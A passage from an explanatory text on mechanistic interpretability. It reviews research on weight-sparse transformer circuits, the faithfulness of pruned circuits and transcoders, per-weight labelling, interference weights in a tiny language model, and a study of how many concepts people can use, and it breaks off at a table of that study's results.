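up to a constant factor. It writes $d$ to a channel that represents the depth of the list. A second head, in layer 4, uses $d$ as its query. This head has an attention sink, an extra constant in the denominator that lets it ignore all the tokens. With a single earlier token of key $k$ and a sink of $s$, its attention to the token would be

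$$\frac{e^{dk}}{e^{dk}+e^{s}},$$

which is close to 0 if $dk$ is well below $s$ and close to 1 if it is well above. When the attention is high, the network predicts two brackets.

Suppose $k$ is 140 and $s$ is 10, which are also invented numbers. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives $d=0.05$ and an attention of 5 percent, so the network closes a flat list. Two brackets among 20 tokens give $d=0.1$ and an attention of 98 percent, so it closes a nested one. But two brackets among 40 tokens give $d=0.05$, so the network should close the nested list as if it were flat. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the network close that list as if it were nested.

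Gao and colleagues observed both mistakes. They made the network close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. The unpruned network also closed nested lists with one bracket more often as the lists got longer, and these errors closely tracked the strength of the depth channel.

These predictions are the paper's best evidence that a circuit can describe the full network. Gao and colleagues predicted from a handful of nodes how the network would fail on inputs they had not used to find those nodes. Dense networks of similar ability also fail on long lists, so the failure alone doesn't prove that a network contains this circuit. The dense networks may well average brackets in much the same way, but Gao and colleagues traced the average only in the sparse network.

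### Connections outside the circuit

The string circuit has four main components: two neurons, one channel that serves as query and key, and one value channel. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person who understands the circuit knows what those 9 edges do when a string needs closing, but not what the other 32 do or when they matter. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit from the edges alone, without examples of the task, because there are only 41 to check.

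The bracket circuit is much less self-contained. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They say the same of their circuit for telling sets from strings, which uses seven attention channels with 100 edges between them.

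Some of the bracket circuit's simplicity comes from hand editing. Two attention layers write to the depth channel, and the later one mostly amplifies the earlier one. Gao and colleagues removed the later layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. To test this edit, they replaced the later signal with a linear function of the earlier one throughout the training text. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the signal. They warn that rescaling is a powerful tool that could hide a second function of the same node.

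Each of the three circuits took about a researcher-day to interpret, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. At that rate, one person would need about 40 years to interpret ten thousand behaviours, and would still have to find out how the behaviours interact when several are active at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* instead tries to interpret the weights one at a time.

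Gao and colleagues are also cautious about whether their circuits are faithful. Mean ablation freezes each irrelevant node at its average. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires the circuit to still work when the node's value is replaced with one it took on some other text. Suppose a node is 0 on 99 percent of tokens and 10 on the rest. Freezing it at its average of 0.1 shows only that the circuit works when the node is near 0, while random replacement also tests the cases where it is 10. Gao and colleagues found random replacement, which is only one part of causal scrubbing, much harder to pass than mean ablation.

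Causal scrubbing also requires any two values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. If a neuron detects string variables, for example, swapping one value above its threshold for another shouldn't affect the answer. The circuits pass this test on some tasks and fail it on others. In the bracket circuit, the exact size of the depth signal matters. Gao and colleagues conclude that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

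### What sparse training costs

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that do this are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip, but they are of little use when the weights are scattered among zeros. Sparse training also leaves many neurons that never activate. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but Gao and colleagues believe that networks like theirs will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody will be able to build the most capable models this way.

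They report that a wider network with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls this an unsolved problem.

One way around the inefficiency of sparse networks is to use them to study dense ones. Gao and colleagues took a trained dense network and trained sparse networks to match it, along with "bridges" that translate between the sparse and dense activations at each layer. In one sparse network, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.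 These results are encouraging, but they cover only two channels in small networks, which is far from a full translation.

In their announcement, Gao and colleagues say their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied by asking how they would get to larger circuits. He supposed that the circuitry for a model's "high-level goals and principles" would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

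Gao and colleagues concede much of this. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large and complicated even if their method scales well, and people may need automated tools to make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, a network could have only readable nodes and edges and still have no circuit that a person could follow, as with the functions of 20 inputs that need at least 30,000 gates.

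### Circuits that solve the task differently

All of this assumes that a small circuit shows how the full network does a task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026), a replication, casts doubt on that assumption. Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple English stories. Three were sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and one was dense, with 1.4 million weights.

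Drori used three tasks, two of them about pronouns. In the first, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, it finishes sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her". In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse networks did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits he inspected also looked interpretable.

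He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

The network needs to distinguish male from female names for its normal work, so the nonsense circuit didn't have to create that distinction. But nothing in that work requires the full network to output "is" after a man's name, and the program still found nodes that would do it. A network with 10,000 nodes has about $3.6\times10^{87}$ different sets of 30 nodes, and some of them will do things that the full network never does. The threefold difference in size is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance how many nodes the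 true circuit for a task should have, so a researcher can't use size to reject a false one.

Drori also compared what the same parts do before and after pruning. In the full network, one attention head looks back from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pronoun circuit, the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens, because pruning deleted every query and key. The circuit still works because it kept only value channels that are strong on names and very weak on everything else. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the network doesn't need to find the name, and would miss a crucial part of how it works.

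A description of what a node does can be correct for a pruned circuit but wrong for the full network. One node in a pruned circuit is negative for questions and about zero for other sentences, so it looks like a question detector. In the full network, its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Another node appears to record the gender of the first name in the sentence, but in the full network its value at the final token doesn't depend on the first name.

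Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a more drastic change in GPT-2, an ordinary language model, after removing the 30 percent of its neurons with the smallest weights. Researchers had already identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and all 26 were still in place. But the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Removing neurons outside a circuit can therefore reverse the effect of a component inside it.

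### A hundred pruning runs

Drori's most telling test concerns sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The pronoun refers to the first person. In the sentences he used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two rules work equally well:

- give the pronoun that matches the first name;
- give the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. In "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the right answer is "her", but the second rule gives "him". The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have mostly used something like the first rule.

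Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the 77 circuits had captured only the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences. A researcher who tested one of these circuits only on opposite-gender sentences would have judged it a success, and would then have used it to predict the wrong answer on most same-gender sentences.

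The pruning sentences couldn't distinguish the two rules, and including same-gender sentences would probably have eliminated the bad circuits. But Drori knew which sentences to add only because the task is so simple that he could list both rules. For a more complex behaviour, many rules may agree on every example a researcher has collected. She wants to learn from the circuit which rule the network uses, but this method picks whichever one takes the fewest nodes.

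Drori blames the pruning program, not sparse training, and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. He also set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He chose zeros early on because they usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

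The replication doesn't show that the string and bracket circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues used averages, studied larger networks and checked those circuits by hand. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in the full network, which Drori's bad circuits fail to do. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, and the comparison in which sparse circuits came out 16 times smaller covers all twenty tasks, so most of its circuits haven't been checked this way. If a faithful circuit needs many more nodes than the smallest one that gives the right answers, the true ratio of dense to sparse circuit size could be larger or smaller than 16.

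### How deleting nodes can produce the right answer

Part of the problem is normalization, which rescales a transformer's residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the score for the right token, for a total of 10. If the program keeps only 5 of them, they add 0.5. But if deleting the other nodes makes the residual stream 20 times smaller, normalization scales it up 20 times more than before, and the score is 10 again. The 5 remaining nodes then seem to produce a score that took 100 nodes in the full network.

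Drori tested this by recording the scaling factors in the full network and forcing the circuit to use them. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. The new circuits also did better on same-gender sentences in a sparse network with 3,072 residual channels but, to his surprise, worse in one with 1,024. Normalization therefore can't be the only cause.

Another commenter, who works on splitting networks' weights into simpler parts, suggested a more general explanation. In a big network, many nodes have strong effects that cancel out. For example, one node might add 3 to the score for "her" while another subtracts 3, so together they leave the score unchanged. If a program keeps the first node and deletes the second, the resulting circuit predicts "her", even though this pair didn't cause the full network to predict it. With enough such pairs, the program can produce almost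 any answer by choosing which nodes to delete.

The commenter suggests ablating only some of the nodes outside the circuit at a time, instead of all of them at once. After a researcher chooses which nodes to keep, a second program, the adversary, searches for a set of other nodes whose ablation makes the circuit fail. If the circuit works only when the node that subtracts 3 is ablated, the adversary can leave that node on, and the circuit no longer produces the answer. To pass, a circuit has to work whether the other nodes are on or off. A milder version of the test chooses the nodes to ablate at random.

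An adversary that could choose freely for every input could add up many small, meaningless effects until even a faithful circuit failed. The commenter's group therefore makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs. That restriction is a judgement call, and a different one could give a different circuit. Faithfulness scores generally depend on such details. In a case study of one published circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* found that using averages instead of values from other prompts raised the score dramatically, while ablating at the specific token positions in the circuit's definition lowered it dramatically.

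### Later work on sparse circuits

Drori proposed finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning program to optimize it, and then checking whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits. Two projects from later in 2026 improve other parts of the method but still test circuits by ablating everything outside them.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the cost of sparse training. They take a table of weights $W$ from an ordinary trained model and look for two sparse tables whose product is almost the same,

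$$W\approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The method worked on single weight matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it replaced all 48 main weight matrices at once, after some further training to keep small errors from building up.

Yan and colleagues find a circuit by ranking the units by their estimated effect on the task and keeping the top ones. They don't search combinations of units for the lowest loss, which should leave less room for the cancellations that the commenter described. They also test each circuit on examples not used for the ranking. But these examples come from the same task, as opposite-gender sentences would in Drori's experiment, and they set the ablated units to their averages, with zeros as a check. A circuit with the wrong rule could still pass.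 $AB$ and $W$ may also differ in a way that matters on unusual inputs. And sparse weights don't always make computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular, but not its computation.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restrict the neurons instead of the weights. Their five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons per layer, and only the eight most active can respond to each token. To measure how readable the neurons are, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron and then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well.

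Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all other neurons set to zero, a circuit of 11 neurons reaches 95 percent of that probability. Deleting those 11 neurons from the full model reduces the probability to 20 percent of its original value. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. When they reversed and amplified a neuron that represents hunger, the probability of "eat" fell sharply and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

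This last result is good evidence that the neuron matters in the way its label suggests. The small circuits are weaker evidence, because each has to work for only one prompt, and Drori's 77 circuits show that even success on a whole set of prompts can be misleading. The small circuits consist only of neurons, so they don't explain how the attention heads move information from "hungry" to the end of the sentence. Korznikov and colleagues themselves write that measures of faithfulness are proxies, because nobody knows the true circuit.

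### Replacing parts of a model with readable copies

Sparse transformers have one clear advantage over transcoders, a popular tool for explaining ordinary models: their circuits are made of the model's own nodes. A transcoder is a separate, wide layer that learns to predict the output of one of the model's layers from that layer's input, using only a few active features at a time. Researchers trace circuits through these features, but the transcoder is a copy of the layer and may produce the same outputs by a different computation.

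Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in an informal note. His model takes the absolute value of each input separately, which two simple neurons per input can do exactly:

$$|x_i|=\max(0,x_i)+\max(0,-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a new feature that detects this one input and produces the whole answer for it. Training favours this feature because it handles the repeated input with one active feature, whereas the true method needs three active neurons.

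The transcoder produces the right output but gives a wrong explanation of how the model computes it. Someone who read the transcoder would conclude that the model had memorized a particular input, when the model treats that input like any other. She would also mispredict the effects of small changes. Lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 changes only the first output of the real model, but in the transcoder it weakens the memorizing feature and so changes all three outputs. Olah fixed this by adding a training penalty for cases where the transcoder's outputs responded to small changes differently from the model's, and the memorizing feature disappeared. He doesn't claim that this will work on real language models.

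A transcoder can also leave out intermediate steps. Suppose a model first computes whether $x$ and $y$ are both on, then combines the result with $z$ in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, could have one feature that reads $x$, $y$ and $z$ and writes the final answer directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that this happens in a small logical model with a known structure, and that the usual penalties for active features encourage it. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two types of transcoder sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

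The model of children's stories gives a rough idea of how large the difference can be, because its true neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one of its layers and matched each neuron to its most similar feature. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with only 1 percent error, but the average similarity between what a neuron adds to that output and what its best match adds was 0.71, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. A sparse autoencoder, which learns only from the layer's outputs, scored 0.47.

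Testing a circuit on unfamiliar inputs would expose many of these errors, as it did in Drori's experiment, but not all of them. Lange, who has studied cross-layer transcoders, gives the example of two models that both multiply any two numbers perfectly. One adds the first number to itself repeatedly, and the other uses the long multiplication taught in schools. Their answers would match on every input, but studying the first model wouldn't show anyone where to change the second to stop it from carrying digits.

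## If every connection had a label, would the model be understood?

A circuit covers one behaviour, but its nodes may do other things on other inputs. In 2026, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim therefore tried to label individual weights across all the kinds of text a network reads. Their goal, as quoted in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), is to write a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a given weight matters.

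### Scoring a label

To label a weight, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set it to zero and run the network over a large body of text. They show a language model the places where the network's predictions change most, and it writes 100 short Python tests for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The test with the best score becomes the label.

To score a test $f$, they compare the network's loss in four conditions. $L_{\text{on}}$ is the loss with the weight in place, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without it. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight works only where the test is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it works only where the test is false. The recovery $r$ and the inverse $v$ are

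$$r=1-\frac{L_f-L_{\text{on}}}{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{on}}},\qquad v=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_{\text{on}}}{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{on}}}.$$

Recovery, $r$, is the share of the weight's benefit that returns if the weight works only where the label applies. The inverse, $v$, is the share that returns if it works only where the label does not apply. A good label has a high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is the smaller of $r$ and $1-v$. A label passes if it scores at least 0.75.

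Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If keeping the weight only where the test is true gives a loss of 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the test is false gives a loss of 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes. A meaningless test that is true at a random 40 percent of positions would recover about 40 percent of the benefit and score about 0.4. Tests that are true at more than half of positions don't count, so a random test should score at most about 0.5.

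The label "import or from" describes a weight in the sparse Python network that Gao and colleagues trained. Its recovery is 100 percent and its inverse is zero, so all of the weight's benefit comes from its effect on those two words. Another weight, in a network trained on simple stories, is labeled "as", with a recovery of 122 percent and an inverse of −22 percent. This weight makes predictions worse on other words, so the network would predict text better if the weight were active only on "as".

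A label can fit one collection of text by accident, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each label again on ten separate samples that the language model had not seen. They count a weight as robustly interpretable only if its label passes on this new text and its score stays reliably above that expected for an uninterpretable weight. By this standard, 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled were interpretable in Gao and colleagues' network, and 9.6 percent were in a sparse story network from Drori's replication. For dense networks, the figures were 1.5 percent in Drori's story network and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a general-purpose language model with 70 million parameters.

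The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse networks, 12 to 31 percent, which appears to include labels that pass on new text but fail the stricter test. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35 percent for sparse networks and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The stricter count is roughly half as high for sparse networks and close to zero for dense ones.

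The percentages also depend on which language model writes the labels. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models, and the share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more labels. The four networks ranked in the same order each time. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to label, but the exact shares depend as much on the labelling method as on the networks.

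They add that the great majority of a sparse network's weights are interpretable if one includes the zeros, which need no explanation. But if only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this would be true even if nobody could label any of the nonzero weights. In Drori's sparse networks, which have 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, a rate of 9.6 percent would give between 48,000 and 125,000 labels and leave the rest unexplained.

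### Nine labels for one neuron

One neuron in Gao and colleagues' network responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method gave each its own label. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, some for two- or three-digit numbers, and others for numbers in general or for other tokens. Together, the labels are more informative than the description "detects digits" because they show which inputs the neuron handles separately.

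But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a label describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Suppose two of the nine weights matter for the number 42. They might add 3 and 2 to the neuron's total, or one might add 3 while the other subtracts 2. The total would be 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the weights could have the same labels in both. The labels also don't show what later layers do with the total.

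In Drori's sparse network, for example, one neuron responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects, because the effects of the other 66 were too small to measure reliably. Six of the 20 raise the neuron's value on verbs of speech, and three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed". Another seven respond to commas and full stops. These help explain why the neuron is strongly negative on "is" and "are", which often come just after punctuation in these stories. This account of the neuron is fairly good, but it required the signs of the weights and some knowledge of the stories as well as the labels.

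Most labels concern only the current token, and a smaller number involve the one next to it. Even the longer tests rarely cover more than two or three adjacent tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no labels for tracking a state across a whole text, such as whether a string is still open, although the network's circuit for closing strings depends on such tracking. They suggest that weights may act locally even when the circuits they belong to do not.

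Whether a weight has a label also depends on what the tests can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the network from closing a string too early. When the tests could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the tests also use the previous eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. Some of the unlabelled weights may therefore be interpretable with more expressive tests, such as ones that can check whether a phrase refers to a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their percentages as a lower bound.

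Deleting weights one at a time has a problem that a richer language wouldn't solve. If two weights do the same job and either is enough, deleting just one changes nothing, so each looks useless, even though deleting both would stop the job. A label describes what a weight contributes while all the others stay in place, so predicting the effect of a larger change also requires knowing how the weights work together.

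### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

A more informative label would identify the two things a connection joins and how strongly one affects the other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, labeled connections this way in a very small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained the model normally on English text and code, without making it sparse or readable, and then rewrote it in readable units.

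The model has about 2.9 million weights. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and its residual stream has 256 channels. Its inputs and outputs already have names, because each input is one of 4,096 tokens at one of 1,024 positions, and each output is a score for one of those tokens. The neurons don't have clear meanings, so Turner and colleagues used a transcoder to replace them with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret.

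They then calculated the virtual weights, which are the direct linear effects of one unit on another. Suppose there are only two channels. The token "IN" adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second, and the score for "E" is three times the first channel minus the second. The virtual weight from "IN" to "E" is then 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. With 256 channels, each virtual weight is the sum of 256 products, and calculating them for a whole family of connections amounts to multiplying the model's matrices.

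The virtual weights fall into six families. The factor of 4 in the table stands for the four attention heads.

| From | To | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Outputs | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features | Outputs | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Outputs | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
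| Tokens and positions, through attention | Features | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Tokens and positions, as queries | Tokens and positions, as keys | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| **Total** | | | **331,350,016** |

Rewriting the model in readable units therefore gives it more than a hundred times as many weights. The original network saves space by sending everything through the same 256 channels, so connecting every input to every output takes only 5,120 × 256 + 256 × 4,096 weights, or about 2.4 million. Giving each pair its own weight takes 21 million, and the attention heads and features account for the rest of the increase.

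The rewritten model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only with a correction for the transcoder's errors. That correction doesn't belong to any single virtual weight, and Turner and colleagues left it out of their measurements.

Most of the growth would have happened without the transcoder. About 210 million of the virtual weights connect only tokens, positions and outputs, so they don't depend on the choice of units for the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can give explanations as sparse as those from a sparse autoencoder's features. Even so, if Turner and colleagues had kept their model's 1,024 neurons instead of the 4,096 features, they would still have had about 240 million virtual weights.

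In larger models, the features are a much bigger problem because there are so many connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that the number of virtual weights between features grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features make a hundred trillion pairs. They were already training transcoders with tens of millions of features and worried that they would eventually need billions.

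### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". It has read as far as "IN", and the right next token is "E". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output goes to "utions". This weight is easy to read. It raises the score for "utions" whenever the current token is "IN". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

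Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, a connection between readable units that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It arises from superposition, where a network represents more things than it has channels by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share two channels if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If each feature reads its own direction, it has a weight of 1 from itself and −0.5 from each of the other two. The −0.5 connections aren't useful, but three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. The tiny model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 channels, so it can't avoid unwanted connections. It also can't adjust the weight from "IN" to "utions" without affecting other connections.

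Olah and colleagues found that, in their simplified models, interference weights could be as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights would not remove all the interference. They also trained the same network from two random starts. The useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

To find interference weights in a real language model, Turner and colleagues use two measures. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score for token $j$, the effectiveness is

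$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the unit the weight comes from, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when someone removes the weight. It is negative if the model does better without the weight.

Suppose the weights from "IN" to two tokens are both 2, and $s$ is 1. If, at some point in the text, the first token has a probability of 0.5, its weight has an effectiveness of 0.5. If the second has a probability of 0.0001, its weight has an effectiveness of 0.0002. Removing the first weight would raise the loss by 1.43 if its token were the right answer. Removing the second would lower the loss by about 0.00009 if its token were wrong. Both weights look equally important in a table of virtual weights, but the second has almost no effect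 because other parts of the model have already made its token very unlikely.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both plausible in a word in capitals. However, large weights are not always misleading. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text are very helpful, and they go to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that make up Chinese characters.

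A readable weight can also mislead when another contribution cancels its effect. One feature responds to line breaks in repeated blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. Attention activates the feature when the surrounding text looks like code, while negative weights from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, suppress it on those tokens. Someone who labelled the position weights correctly but one at a time might wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

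### How many virtual weights can go

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1 percent less probability on average. Removing 45 percent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, removing 70 percent raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07. Even after the 70 percent removal, 99 million weights remained to interpret. When they kept only 1 percent of the weights, roughly as many as the original network has, the model became much worse.

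Helpfulness indicates more directly which weights a reader needs, but calculating it takes a lot of computation. Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights by running the model on a billion tokens of text. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6 percent of the weights, and 12.7 percent had no effect.

About 40 percent of the sampled weights had negative average helpfulness, and pure noise would put roughly equal numbers on each side of zero, so the first figure does not show that nearly half the weights are useful. A better test counts only weights whose helpfulness is clearly distinguishable from zero. Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent of the weights still pass this test, which means tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

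Most of those weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of the virtual weights provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, counting only the weights that help. That would be about 8 million weights, still almost three times as many as in the original network. Reaching 99 percent of the total helpfulness would take 13.6 percent of the weights, or about 45 million.

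The estimate of 2.43 percent is encouraging but uncertain. It depends on about 189 weights, the most helpful in the sample, and a different sample might have given a different figure. It also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Turner and colleagues expect removing many at once to have additional effects, so a model with only the best 8 million weights might not keep 90 percent of its ability.

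### Would other units need fewer connections?

The pessimistic conclusion is that making units readable multiplies the number of parts. The original network has too few weights for each to have a clear meaning. In the rewritten one, most connections have clear meanings at both ends, but there are far too many connections. A computer can calculate all 331 million virtual weights from fewer than five million numbers in the network and the transcoder, so the weights aren't independent facts, but people couldn't read that shorter description in the first place.

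Turner and colleagues are more optimistic. They suspect that the problem is their choice of units, and that the same model could be much sparser in a different basis, or set of units. For example, tokens that end words might lead to tokens that begin new ones. If 1,000 endings all have the same effect on 1,000 beginnings, connecting every pair takes a million virtual weights. Adding one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000 connections, which a person can describe in a sentence.

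Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) look for new units of this kind in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They divide each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

where each piece multiplies a column of numbers $u_c$ by a row of numbers $v_c^{\top}$, and $\Delta$ is whatever remains. A block of a million equal weights would be a single piece. Their method tries to make as few pieces as possible necessary for each prediction. It must also be possible to delete the unnecessary ones in any combination, even one that an adversary picks, as in the test that the commenter on Drori's post suggested.

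Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces were easy to interpret, and they used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. This is good evidence that weights can be divided into better units than single connections. It doesn't show that the whole model is simple, because different predictions may need different pieces. Turner and colleagues also expect interference to reappear when someone multiplies such pieces together to find how they affect one another. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubts that transformers are very sparse, but would not be surprised if small ones had complete, sparse explanations that people could understand.

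Gao and colleagues avoid much of this problem by making the network sparse from the start. A post on their work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. Turner and colleagues' figures come from a model that nobody designed to be readable, so they don't show that a sparse network would need a hundred times as many weights. The labels of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also don't show that a person could work out how a sparse network's weights fit together.

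Even with good units and few connections, the effect of one weight can depend on the rest of the text. Suppose an attention head gives the token "dog" a score of 3 and the only other token a score of 0. The head then gives "dog" 95 percent of its attention. Adding a third token with a score of 6 reduces that share to 5 percent, although the weights haven't changed. A reader who knows exactly how the weight for "dog" affects its score still needs the scores of all the other tokens to tell whether "dog" will affect the prediction.

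## How many readable parts can a person follow?

Koh and colleagues' bird model describes each photograph with 112 concepts, and some tools for explaining image models use more than a thousand. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can use and put the upper limit at 32, but this figure mostly reflects what people preferred.

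### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each looked at ten photographs that a model had sorted into kinds of scene, such as "bedroom". For each photograph, they marked the concepts they could see on a list, such as "bed" and "sofa". A computer added up the weights of the marked concepts to score four scenes, and the participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Separate groups had lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, and a fourth group instead saw ten example photographs for each scene.

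| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

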